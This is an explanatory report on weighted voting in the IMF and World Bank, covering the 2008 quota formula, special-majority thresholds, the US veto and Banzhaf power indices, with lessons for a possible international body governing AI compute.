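# Votes weighted by contribution: the stalled IMF quota reform and what it implies for governing AI compute

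## Weighted votes, IMF quotas and compute regimes: the background

Under weighted voting, the members of an organisation cast unequal numbers of votes. Companies have long used it, giving shareholders one vote per share, but it is less common among states. China and Tuvalu each have one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency, China has 306,281 votes and Tuvalu has 1,477, according to the appendices to the IMF's annual report (2025).

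When an institution weights votes by contribution, changing the weights requires some members to accept a smaller share of the vote. A reform of IMF votes agreed in 2010 took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress withheld its approval for five years. A future body governing AI chips could face the same difficulty if its founders weighted votes by who makes or owns the chips.

States have two main alternatives to weighted voting. Under one state, one vote, a majority decides and no single member can block the decision. Unanimity gives every member, however small, the power to block decisions. Turkey used that power in March 2011 to hold up NATO's planning for the air campaign over Libya.

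*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) sorted 266 intergovernmental organisations by voting rule. Roughly 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). That overview is a rough research note, and its author says much of it came from conversations with language models. Weighted votes are most common in development banks, where the weights depend on capital, and in organisations that manage trade in a single commodity, where they depend on exports and imports.

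### How the IMF and the World Bank count votes

The IMF has 191 members, and each commits a sum called its quota. The member pays up to a quarter of it in widely accepted currencies or in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the IMF's own unit of account, and the rest in its own currency (Beijing Review, 2010). One SDR was worth about 1.30 US dollars in late 2024. The quota sets what a member must contribute and most of its voting power, guides how much it may borrow, and determines its share when the IMF issues new SDRs to all members (IMF, 2026).

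Every member receives the same number of basic votes, and on top of them one vote for each SDR 100,000 of quota. A member with quota $Q$ therefore has

$$V = b + \frac{Q}{100{,}000}$$

votes, where $b$ is the basic allotment. The basic votes of all members together make up 5.502 percent of the total, a proportion that the IMF (2010) gives in its quota tables. With 5,041,052 votes in all, $b$ comes to 1,452.

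Basic votes double the weight of a very small IMF member such as Malawi and take less than one percentage point from the largest, the United States. Malawi has 2,840 votes, of which 1,452 are basic and 1,388 come from its quota of about SDR 139 million. Its quota share, meaning its quota as a percentage of all quotas, is 0.03 percent, while its voting share, which also counts basic votes, is 0.06 percent. The United States has a quota share of 17.42 percent and a voting share of 16.49 percent.

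The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's main lending arm, allocates votes in nearly the same way as the IMF. Its 189 members hold shares in its capital, each share carries one vote, and basic votes make up 5.55 percent of the total, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Percentage of Subscription by Country*. Proposals to raise that percentage come up repeatedly. The Bretton Woods Project objects in *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) that even doubling or tripling the basic votes would leave the great majority of votes tied to capital. The group campaigns for reform of both institutions, but its arithmetic is sound because three times 5.55 percent is still under 17 percent.

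The table gives voting shares for nine members. The IMF's figures are for 30 April 2025, and the World Bank's figures, from *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*, are for 16 April 2026.

| Member | IMF votes | IMF voting share (%) | IBRD voting share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 16.49 | 15.98 |
| Japan | 309,657 | 6.14 | 6.88 |
| China | 306,281 | 6.08 | 5.75 |
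| Germany | 267,796 | 5.31 | 4.09 |
| India | 132,596 | 2.63 | 2.95 |
| Brazil | 111,872 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| Netherlands | 88,817 | 1.76 | 1.88 |
| South Korea | 87,279 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Malawi | 2,840 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The IMF classes China, India, Brazil and Malawi as emerging and developing economies, its term for members outside its group of advanced economies. The two columns differ by more than rounding (Germany has 5.31 percent in one and 4.09 in the other), which suggests that economic size alone does not determine the shares. An IMF formula based mainly on GDP calculates a quota share for each member, but the members set the actual shares by agreement.

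All powers of the IMF rest with its Board of Governors, on which each member has one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The board may delegate all but certain reserved powers to the Executive Board, which has 25 directors and runs daily business. According to the IMF, the governors normally meet once a year, while the Executive Board usually meets several times a week under the Managing Director. Seven members, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, each have their own director. Nearly all the others share a director with other countries. Malawi is in a group of 14 African states whose director casts 1.83 percent of the votes, and another director casts 1.40 percent on behalf of 17 more. The World Bank has the same two tiers.

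The IMF must hold a general review of quotas at least every five years. Members then decide whether to increase the total and whether some of them should have a larger share. An equiproportional increase, which raises every quota by the same percentage, brings in money without changing quota shares. Changing the shares is harder. Any change in quotas needs a special majority of 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can veto it alone. Each member must also formally consent to its own increase, which for some requires an act of the legislature.

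### Why the founders tied votes to money

Delegates from 44 governments designed the IMF and the World Bank at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The United States was the only large creditor among them, and most of the others expected to borrow. If each state had had one vote, the borrowers could have set the terms of loans made largely with American money. Congress had to approve US membership and had little reason to accept that arrangement.

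The IMF's weighted voting had a precedent in commodity organisations, which began to weight votes between the wars. Forethought, following a 1980 survey by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, attributes this to their narrow functions and to a measure, exports and imports, that was easy to define. Later in the 1940s, the United States and its allies drew up a charter for an International Trade Organization that gave each member one vote, but the organisation never came into being. American power was much the same in the IMF and trade negotiations, which suggests that the IMF's pooled money made the difference, though two cases cannot settle it.

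The founders gave each member 250 basic votes as a concession to the legal equality of states. As quotas grew, these made up a shrinking share of all votes, until the members agreed to fix basic votes as a percentage of the total.

Later defenders of weighting include Gianaris, who contends in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* that the system is essential to the efficient operation of both institutions. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) argues more bluntly that large states without extra votes may take part less, or use their influence behind the scenes to undo what the group decides. One of its examples is the Kassebaum Amendment of 1985, by which the US Congress threatened to cut the American contribution to the United Nations unless members' votes on the budget matched what they paid.

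An IMF vote costs every member SDR 100,000 of quota. In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) calculate that voting power at the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times more than rich ones, relative to GDP, and that high-income countries hold 70 percent of the votes. Cost only partly explains this imbalance, because a poor country that found the money would still need the other members to agree to a larger quota.

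### What weighting gains and what it costs

The standard theory starts from decision costs, which are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes, and exploitation costs, which are the losses of outvoted members. Posner and Sykes (2014) use these to compare voting thresholds in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*. They argue that the closer a rule comes to unanimity, the fewer members it leaves exposed to such losses, but the longer decisions take. They find every major voting system unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member pays an amount that rises with the square of the number of votes it casts, but concede that it may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

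Weighting changes who bears the exploitation costs. Blake and Payton judge voting rules by whether states keep control over outcomes, whether the necessary members join, whether members comply, and whether the organisation can respond when circumstances change. Weighted votes do best on membership, because a state whose money or cooperation is essential is more willing to join if it has matching influence. Smaller members lose control, and Blake and Payton expect them to comply less because they had little influence over the decisions they must carry out. They infer this from incentives; their data record the voting rule each organisation adopted at its founding but do not measure compliance.

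In theory, whether weighted voting makes an institution responsive depends on whether the members with the most votes agree. The IMF has been active for most of its life, and the usual explanation is that the advanced economies, which hold most of the votes, broadly agreed on its purpose. When a member with a large share of the votes disagrees, that share lets it block decisions.

The seven large advanced economies of the G7 hold 41 percent of the votes at the IMF and 40 percent at the IBRD. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* says that half of the votes is enough to approve a project at the IBRD, so the G7 needs few partners to outvote smaller members there. Formal votes are rare at both institutions, whose boards prefer consensus. But directors can add up the votes beforehand, and a director who knows he would lose has little reason to demand a formal vote.

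One reason a weak state might accept weighted voting is that it can leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decide by weighted or majority vote than in those that require unanimity. They interpret the clause as insurance for weaker members against later decisions that go against them. How well it protects a state depends on what the state would give up by leaving. Some organisations protect smaller members through the voting rule itself, by requiring a double majority, meaning a majority of members as well as a majority of the weighted votes.

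### Compute, and who makes it

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Governments are interested in it as a point of control because the chips are physical objects that are hard to make, and only a handful of firms can make the best ones.

Those firms are based in different countries. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. Factories use lithography machines to print the designs onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC fabricates the chips, largely in Taiwan. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead in making the stacks of very fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor, and the American firm Micron is their main rival. The finished chips go into data centres, where the United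 States has the most capacity, followed by China. China is also building up its own firms along the whole supply chain, partly because the United States and its allies restrict what it may buy.

A supplier state here is one whose firms design or make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. An importing state depends on others for the advanced chips it uses. Most states are importing states, and the supplier states are not always those with the most IMF votes. The Netherlands and South Korea are suppliers, but each has less than 2 percent of the votes. Taiwan, also a supplier, has none because it is not an IMF member.

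A compute regime would be an international arrangement with rules for AI chips or their use and a governing body to make decisions. No such regime with votes weighted by chips or compute exists. If states created one, its governing body might decide which buyers may receive advanced chips, how large a data centre or training run can be before it requires inspection, and what happens when a member breaks the rules. It would also have to decide how to revise members' voting shares.

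The founders of an international body governing AI compute would face a problem similar to the one at Bretton Woods in 1944. Without the United States, or without the few states that control lithography and fabrication, the body's rules would cover little of the world's chip supply, so those states could ask for votes to match their control over it. Importing states would then be bound by decisions they could rarely block, and the right to leave would do little to protect a country that had nowhere else to buy chips.

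The parallel with the IMF is loose in two respects. A quota is money that a member has made available to the others, whereas a state with many chips need not have contributed anything. The choice of measure is also much less obvious than it was for the commodity organisations. Votes weighted by chip design would favour the United States, votes weighted by fabrication would favour Taiwan if the other members let it join, and votes weighted by installed capacity would give China far more votes than either of the other measures. Countries' shares under each measure would also shift as factories and data centres open elsewhere, perhaps much faster than national shares of world GDP do. Whether votes weighted by chips or compute would keep power with today's suppliers therefore depends on which measure the founders pick, and on whether the members it favours at the start could later block updates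 to the voting shares.

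## How the IMF turns economic size into votes

The formula that IMF members use as a starting point when they negotiate over quotas dates from 2008. It takes four economic measures, each as a member's percentage of the total for all members, and combines them into a calculated quota share, the share of all quotas that the member would hold if the formula alone decided. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report that makes the case for giving developing countries more votes, set it out as

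$$\text{CQS} = (0.5\,Y + 0.3\,O + 0.15\,V + 0.05\,R)^{0.95}$$

where CQS is the calculated quota share, $Y$ is GDP, $O$ openness, $V$ variability and $R$ reserves. The IMF then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

### What the formula counts

GDP carries half the weight in the quota formula. The IMF averages it over three years and blends two versions. GDP converted at market exchange rates makes up 60 percent of the blend, and GDP converted at purchasing power parity (PPP), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, makes up 40 percent. A haircut in Malawi adds far less to GDP than the same haircut in London at market rates, but about as much at PPP. GDP is larger at PPP than at market rates for 142 of 190 members, most of them poorer states. Many of these want PPP to count for more, and they also argue that market rates swing too much. *IMF Quota Share Realignment*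 (2024), a note Brazil wrote while chairing the G20, also gives the case for market rates: the method is better established, and countries pay each other at those rates.

Openness is the sum of what a country receives from and pays to the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years. It favours rich trading economies. Ten countries account for 54 percent of the world total, and all but China are high-income. Openness accounts for 70 percent of Luxembourg's calculated share, and GDP for 5 percent. Critics object that the measure uses gross flows, so a component that crosses a border twice on its way into a finished product counts twice. They also question whether trade inside a currency union should count, since German sales to France are included but Texan sales to California are not. Defenders answer that such trade shows how far the union's members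 have integrated. A body that weighted votes by trade in AI chips would also have to decide how to handle double counting, because a chip can cross several borders before it is used.

Variability measures how far a country's current receipts and net capital flows stray from their trend over 13 years. It was meant to show how likely a member is to need a loan. According to Colodenco and colleagues, IMF studies of 2013 and 2014 found no evidence that it does, and advanced economies account for 53 percent of the variable. It is also so closely correlated with openness that it adds little information. But for about three-quarters of emerging and developing economies, it contributes more than its 15 percent weight to the calculated share, so dropping it could hurt many small ones.

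Reserves are a country's official holdings of foreign currency, gold and SDRs. This variable helps countries with large reserves, above all China, which has 26.4 percent of the total. Japan is next with 10.4 percent.

The exponent of 0.95 compresses the differences between members. If one member's weighted sum is 1,000 times another's, the exponent reduces the ratio to about 708 to 1. The eight largest members lose share as a result, and all the others gain. *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* (Tran, 2024) prints the 0.95 as a multiplier, but a multiplier would shrink every figure by the same 5 percent, and the rescaling would undo it.

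### A worked example: China

In the data for 2020 to 2022, China had 18.3 percent of world GDP at market rates and 19.1 percent at PPP. The blend is

$$Y = 0.6 \times 18.3 + 0.4 \times 19.1 = 18.6$$

Its share of reserves was 26.4 percent. Its share of variability was about 13 percent, which is what remains after the 53 percent of the advanced economies and the 34 percent of the other emerging and developing economies. For openness, assume 11 percent, a value chosen to fit the published result. The weighted sum is then

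$$0.5 \times 18.6 + 0.3 \times 11 + 0.15 \times 13 + 0.05 \times 26.4 \approx 15.9$$

Written as a decimal and raised to the power 0.95, this becomes 0.174. Doing the same for every member raises the total above 1, to about 1.19 if the assumed openness is right. Dividing 0.174 by that total gives China's published calculated share of 14.61 percent.

The last step is to convert quotas into votes. Apart from basic votes, the IMF has about 4,763,700 votes that depend on quotas. With 14.61 percent of these, China would have about 696,000 votes. Its 1,452 basic votes would bring the total to about 697,400, or 13.8 percent of all votes, more than twice its current share.

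### Calculated and actual shares

The table compares the shares members hold with the shares the formula gives them. The calculated shares come from the IMF's 2024 data update, as Colodenco and colleagues report it.

| Member or group | Actual quota share (%) | Calculated quota share (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43 | 14.78 | −2.65 |
| China | 6.40 | 14.61 | +8.21 |
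| Japan | 6.47 | 4.34 | −2.13 |
| India | 2.75 | 3.64 | +0.89 |
| France | 4.23 | 2.93 | −1.30 |
| European Union | 26.19 | 22.80 | −3.39 |

For India and France, this report derives the actual share from the member's votes, then adds the published gap to get the calculated share. France's voting share, 4.03 percent, comes from HK01's Chinese-language article *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼*.

Fifteen countries account for 70 percent of the total mismatch, while for 142 of the 190 members the gap is no more than a tenth of a percentage point in either direction. Some European states are under-represented by this measure. Switzerland would gain 0.68 percentage points, Luxembourg 0.41 and Ireland 0.40, largely because openness is weighted so heavily.

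The gap for China is growing. Using the IMF's 2021 update, Tran put China's calculated share at 13.7 percent and Japan's at 4.9 percent. China's share was nearly a percentage point higher in the 2024 data, while Japan's has fallen since the 2021 update. The IMF (2025) has extended the data by another year, to 2023.

Most poorer countries would lose if the members redistributed all quotas strictly by the 2008 formula. Only 27 percent of emerging and developing economies would gain, and the combined share of those other than China would fall from 32.04 to 31.79 percent. Sub-Saharan Africa's share would drop from 3.53 to 2.72 percent, and that of Latin America and the Caribbean from 7.92 to 6.46 percent. The share of the quarter of members with the lowest income per head would fall from 3.44 to 2.85 percent. The United States would end with 13.99 percent of the votes, too few to keep its veto.

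### Why the gap persists

Members don't have to follow the formula, because the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, prescribe no method for distributing quotas. In 1944 the founders considered national income, reserves, trade and fluctuations in exports. Colodenco and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe the weights on these variables as reverse-engineered to fit a political bargain among the major economies. In 2010 the members judged that the 2008 formula could not produce the shift towards developing countries that they wanted, so they used it to distribute only 60 percent of a quota increase and distributed the rest by ad hoc rules based mostly on GDP.

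The members reaffirmed this looser role in April 2026 in the Diriyah Guiding Principles, a short text meant to bring their positions closer together. The principles state that formulas should continue to guide changes in quota shares, but "in conjunction with other considerations deemed relevant by the membership", and that no member's share should change excessively in a single review (IMF, 2026).

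The method of distributing new quotas therefore matters at least as much as the formula. Besides equiproportional increases and ad hoc ones for chosen members, the IMF can use a selective increase, which distributes the new quotas according to calculated shares. Let $q$ be a member's actual share, $c$ its calculated share and $g$ the growth of total quotas, so that $g = 0.5$ for an increase of 50 percent. After an equiproportional increase the member's new share is

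$$q' = \frac{q(1+g)}{1+g} = q$$

The growth cancels out and the gap stays exactly as it was, however large the increase. After a selective increase the new share and the remaining gap are

$$q' = \frac{q + gc}{1+g}, \qquad c - q' = \frac{c - q}{1+g}$$

With $g = 0.5$, China's share would rise from 6.40 to 9.14 percent, and its gap would shrink by a third, from 8.21 to 5.47 points. The American share would fall from 17.43 to 16.55 percent, but the United States would keep its veto, with 15.7 percent of the votes. No member's quota would fall in absolute terms. The United States would add about SDR 35 billion to its quota, compared with SDR 41 billion under an equiproportional increase.

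Even a fully selective increase would close gaps slowly. The IMF would have to double its total quotas to halve a gap, and by then the calculated shares would have moved again. Members have also preferred to keep the existing distribution. On average, 70 percent of past increases was equiproportional, as was the entire increase agreed in 2023. If a 50 percent increase were 70 percent equiproportional and the rest followed the formula, China's share would reach only 7.2 percent.

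### Options for a new formula

The members have agreed to work on a new formula, though the Diriyah text records that they disagree on whether the 2008 one still meets its own criteria, which include simplicity and broad acceptability. The previous attempt, a review that ended in 2013, failed over a single variable. Many members supported dropping variability, but they could not agree on where to move its 15 percent weight. Some directors have said they would accept the change if the weight went to openness. Others want it to go to GDP, and have replied that giving it to openness would defeat the purpose because nothing would shift to fast-growing developing economies. G20 Brazil also lists a cap on openness relative to GDP, which has never had consensus, and a population variable, which never had enough support for the IMF's staff to study it.

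Colodenco and colleagues simulated 17 sets of weights and exponents. They kept only those they considered politically feasible, meaning that the United States and the euro area (counted together with the United Kingdom) would keep enough votes to block major decisions and China would not gain enough to do so. Their preferred formula gives GDP a weight of 85 percent and variability 15 percent, drops openness and reserves, and lowers the exponent to 0.903. Because many members want to keep openness, Colodenco and colleagues also offer a version that replaces variability with openness and uses an exponent of 0.905. The table shows the quota shares that would result if members redistributed all quotas by each formula.

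| Member or group | Actual (%) | 2008 formula (%) | GDP and variability (%) | GDP and openness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43 | 14.78 | 15.87 | 15.98 |
| China | 6.40 | 14.61 | 14.82 | 14.84 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 4.34 | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Euro area and UK | 26.48 | 22.07 | 18.60 | 19.57 |
| Developing Asia without China | 6.58 | 9.05 | 10.47 | 10.74 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.53 | 2.72 | 3.55 | 3.31 |
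| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.92 | 6.46 | 7.38 | 7.17 |
| All emerging and developing economies without China | 32.04 | 31.79 | 36.20 | 35.36 |

Full redistribution is a thought experiment. If the members used the preferred formula only to distribute a 50 percent quota increase, each share would move a third of the way toward its formula value. The combined share of the euro area and the United Kingdom would fall from 26.48 to about 23.9 percent.

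The exponent in these proposals helps determine which countries hold a veto. China gained one in simulations that removed variability, with or without openness, and stronger compression was one way to prevent this. The United States would barely keep its veto under the preferred formula, with 15.03 percent of the votes after basic votes, and one more year of data could push it below 15 percent. A formula whose weights and exponent have to produce a particular distribution of vetoes is fairly similar to the 1944 formula.

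Their test of feasibility also looks too easy to pass. The test is whether the euro area and the United Kingdom would keep their joint veto. They would, but their combined voting share would fall from 25.6 to 18.2 percent, and they could use their present votes to block that loss. China's voting share would more than double in every scenario, which is another obstacle. According to The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply*, US and other Western officials have held back changes that would give China more votes, arguing that no consensus exists and that China lacks transparency.

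Developing countries may disagree about what a quota formula should achieve, and their joint demands are hard to combine. The finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called in July 2025 for a formula weighted by economic output and purchasing power, according to a Brazilian official quoted in TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms*. The G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on monetary affairs, asks in its *Communiqué* (2026) for quota shares that reflect changes in economic weight and for more voice for all emerging and developing economies, with protection for the poorest. But sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, and the Middle East and Central Asia all have smaller shares of world GDP than of IMF quotas, even at PPP, so a formula that follows GDP closely will tend to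 shift votes from these regions to Asia.

Protection for the poorest members therefore has to come from something other than the GDP figures, which could be stronger compression, a guarantee that certain quota shares will not fall, or more basic votes. Basic votes made up 11.3 percent of the total when the IMF began. Restoring them to 11 percent, with quotas unchanged, would raise sub-Saharan Africa's voting share from 4.64 to 5.74 percent and cut China's from 6.08 to 5.75 percent. The preferred formula would leave sub-Saharan Africa's share at 4.65 percent. Colodenco and colleagues recommend both a new formula and more basic votes, but doing both would break their own limits. With the preferred formula and basic votes at 11 percent, the United States would have about 14.2 percent of the votes and no veto.

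The IMF has released few details of its work on a replacement. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (October 2026) reported that the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24 wanted protection for small members.

### Credit for voluntary loans

Some members also provide the IMF with money beyond their quotas, which earns them no votes under the 2008 formula. Some open credit lines to it through the New Arrangements to Borrow and bilateral agreements, and some contribute to trusts that lend to poorer countries on easy terms or pay for technical assistance.

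Some members have proposed adding these contributions as a variable, and IMF staff have examined how that might work. The case for it follows from the reasoning of 1944. If contributing money justifies votes, a member that provides more than its quota requires has a claim to more votes. The prospect of votes might also encourage others to lend. Supporters can cite the Diriyah principles, whose preamble mentions the role of voluntary contributions. One principle also ties representation to responsibilities, including "effective support of the IMF", though the principles contain no promise of votes in return.

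In September 2026, the BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors said that voluntary contributions should not influence quotas, representation or voting power, according to a statement reported by Rediff. Several members had already strongly opposed the idea when G20 Brazil described the debate in 2024. One likely reason is that rich countries have more to lend. If loans earned votes, members that are over-represented under the formula could keep their voting share by lending more, and poor countries could not compete.

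G20 Brazil reports some willingness, short of consensus, to recognise exceptionally large contributions case by case without changing the formula. That would limit the effect, but a quota share granted in return for a credit line would still last until the members agreed to change it, even if the credit line expired and the lender declined to renew it.

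## Thresholds and vetoes: why a 16 percent vote can block reform

Changing a member's quota takes 85 percent of all votes at the IMF, while lending it money takes only a simple majority. Leech (2002) explains in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that both the Board of Governors and the Executive Board make most decisions by the default rule, a simple majority of the votes cast. For the exceptions, the Articles of Agreement require 70 or 85 percent of the total voting power, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against.

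### Which decisions need which majority

The table lists the main IMF examples. Those that need more than a simple majority come from the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016).

| Threshold | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Loans to members, choice of the Managing Director, anything else without a special rule |
| 70 percent | Interest rates on IMF loans and on SDRs, postponing a member's repayment, how members pay for a quota increase, suspending a member's voting rights |
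| 85 percent | Changes in quotas, issuing SDRs, selling gold, changing the standard repayment periods, expelling a member, amending the Articles |

Expelling a member also takes a majority of the governors, and an amendment takes three-fifths of the members, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. Three-fifths of the 191 members is 115, so any 77 members can block an amendment, however few votes they have, but they can't block a quota change by number alone.

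A member with voting share $w$ can block a decision alone if the others cannot reach the threshold $q$ without it, which is the case when

$$w > 1 - q$$

A change in IMF quotas needs 85 percent of the total vote, or 4,284,895 of 5,041,052 votes, so a share above 15 percent is enough to block it. The 190 members other than the United States have 4,209,658 votes, which would leave them 75,237 short even if they all agreed.

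No other member has close to enough votes for a veto, but groups of members can form one. Japan, China and Germany together have 17.5 percent. *Reforming IMF and World Bank governance* (Leech and Leech, 2009) named Germany, France and the United Kingdom as a group that could block a majority that included the United States. That was true of the 2008 votes, but their combined share has since fallen to 13.4 percent, so they would now need a partner such as Italy. Eight members of the enlarged BRICS group (China, India, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Egypt and Ethiopia) have 15.7 percent. A joint veto works only while its members vote together, whereas the United States can block a reform alone. The US government can itself be divided, however, because US law requires Congress to approve any amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* infers that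 Congress therefore has a veto too, and Congress later used its power of approval to delay the 2010 package.

The United States has no veto over decisions that require 70 percent of the vote. Blocking one takes more than 30 percent, and the three largest members hold a combined 28.7 percent, so at least four members must act together.

Like the IMF, the IBRD requires larger majorities for some decisions. A simple majority approves projects, but its Articles, as published by Justice Canada, require a three-fourths majority to increase capital. An amendment takes three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes. The United States is the only member with more than 15 percent of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so it can block an amendment alone but not a capital increase. However, each member has a right to buy enough of any new shares to keep its existing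 proportion. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* require all members to accept any change to that right, so even the smallest shareholder could prevent its removal.

### How the thresholds rose

The United States wanted a veto from the start. It had 33 percent of the votes when the founders designed the IMF, and the original Articles, reproduced in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required a four-fifths majority for any change in quotas. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities throughout. He warned in 1943 that smaller countries could combine under the four-fifths rule to block American proposals, so the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to prevent them.

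The move from 80 to 85 percent began with the First Amendment of the IMF's Articles, which took effect in 1969, although accounts of the veto often date it to the Second Amendment, in 1978. The First Amendment, whose text is reproduced in the New Zealand Parliament's *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968* (1968), required 85 percent for quota changes that came out of a general review and left the threshold for other quota changes at 80 percent. It also introduced the 85 percent requirement for decisions such as prescribing new holders of SDRs. The Second Amendment extended the higher threshold to all quota changes and to later amendments.

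Leech attributes the 1969 increase in the threshold to the United States wanting to keep its veto while contributing a smaller share of the money. This can be only part of the explanation, because the United States did not yet need the higher threshold. A 1976 White House paper, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, put the US quota share at 22.93 percent, due to fall to 21.53 percent. Either share was enough for a veto under the four-fifths rule. The immediate beneficiaries in 1969 were groups with between 15 and 20 percent of the votes, including the six members of the European Economic Community, which had pressed for 85 percent in the talks that created the SDR.

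The United States later came to depend on the higher threshold. By 1999 its voting share was 17.55 percent, too small for a veto under the old rule. The higher threshold therefore let it accept a smaller share without losing the power to block. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) told Congress that the 2010 reform would likewise reduce the American share slightly but preserve the veto.

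The World Bank raised its threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 percent in an amendment that its *Articles of Agreement* date to 16 February 1989. Congress had authorised American acceptance in December 1987, according to the U.S. Code's *Additional amendments to Articles of Agreement*. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for investing in private companies, made a parallel change. Another provision of the U.S. Code allows the US governor to accept a rise in the corporation's thresholds from 80 to 85 percent for amendments and from 75 to 80 percent for capital increases.

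The American share is again close to the limit, at about 16 percent in both institutions. If it fell below 15 percent, members could in principle raise the threshold again, perhaps to 87 percent. But every increase also gives other members vetoes. At 87 percent, Germany, France and the United Kingdom would regain their joint veto.

### Measuring power by counting coalitions

A member with twice as many votes as another does not necessarily have twice as much influence. In the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, for example, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each from 1958 to 1972, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had no voting power under this rule, because its vote could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, and each of them had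 an even number of votes.

The Banzhaf index generalises this test. It goes through every coalition of members that could vote in favour and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the coalition wins with it and loses without it. If $\eta_i$ is the number of coalitions in which member $i$ is critical, its share of power is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

Suppose four members, A, B, C and D, have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a coalition needs 51 to win. Of the 16 possible coalitions, counting the empty one, seven win.

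| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | none |

The last column has 12 entries. A appears five times, B and C three times each, and D once, so their shares of power are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50 percent more votes than C but no more power, because any coalition that B can turn into a winner, C can too.

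With a threshold of 85, only two coalitions win. A, B and C together have 90 votes, and all four members have 100. A, B and C are critical in both coalitions and D is critical in neither, so A, B and C each hold a third of the power and D holds none. A now has a veto, but so do B and C, and A's share of power has fallen from 42 to 33 percent.

The sociologist James Coleman distinguished a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate action. The first is the proportion of winning coalitions that would lose without the member, and the second is the proportion of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. Raising the threshold in the example from 51 to 85 illustrates the logic of Keynes's warning. A's power to prevent action rises from 5/7 to 1, but its power to initiate action falls from 5/9 to 1/7. The body as a whole also becomes less able to act, since the proportion of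 coalitions that win drops from 7/16 to 2/16.

### What the indices show for the IMF

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) provides the most recent figures, giving the Banzhaf index for all 191 members of the Board of Governors.

| Member | Power at 50 percent (%) | Voting share (%) | Power at 85 percent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26 | 16.49 | 2.90 |
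| Japan | 5.54 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| China | 5.49 | 6.08 | 2.90 |
| India | 2.43 | 2.63 | 2.73 |
| Brazil | 2.05 | 2.22 | 2.58 |
| Netherlands | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.31 |
| South Korea | 1.60 | 1.73 | 2.28 |
| Malawi | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Under a simple majority, the United States has about 40 percent more power than its share of the votes, and the other large members have slightly less than theirs. Leech found the same pattern in 1999, when the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes and 25.4 percent of the power. Leech and Leech found that raising basic votes to 11 or even 25 percent of the total would not remove this advantage.

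When decisions require 85 percent of the votes, the ranking of members by voting power almost disappears. Leech and Leech calculated that the smallest members' share of power was then 60 percent greater than their share of votes. Leech also calculated the weights that would give each member power equal to its 1999 voting share. The United States would have needed about 14 percent of the votes for decisions by simple majority and almost 70 percent for decisions requiring 85 percent.

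Leech concludes that the United States would gain by giving up its veto. By his Coleman indices for 1999, an 85 percent threshold gives it complete power to prevent action but almost no power to initiate it, while a 50 percent threshold would put both powers at 76 percent. The lower threshold would also make it easier for the IMF to act, because half of all coalitions would win, compared with about one in 80,000 at 85 percent. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz 2016) counts the winning coalitions exactly, using votes from February 2016, and its total implies a similar figure, about one in 87,000.

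The Banzhaf index treats each member as equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. With 191 members voting this way, the yes vote nearly always falls well short of 85 percent. In practice, governments negotiate a proposal before they vote on it, so these results do not mean that the IMF will almost never agree on a quota increase. Leech defends the method as a way to judge voting rules without regard to members' preferences, and the assumption is reasonable for that purpose.

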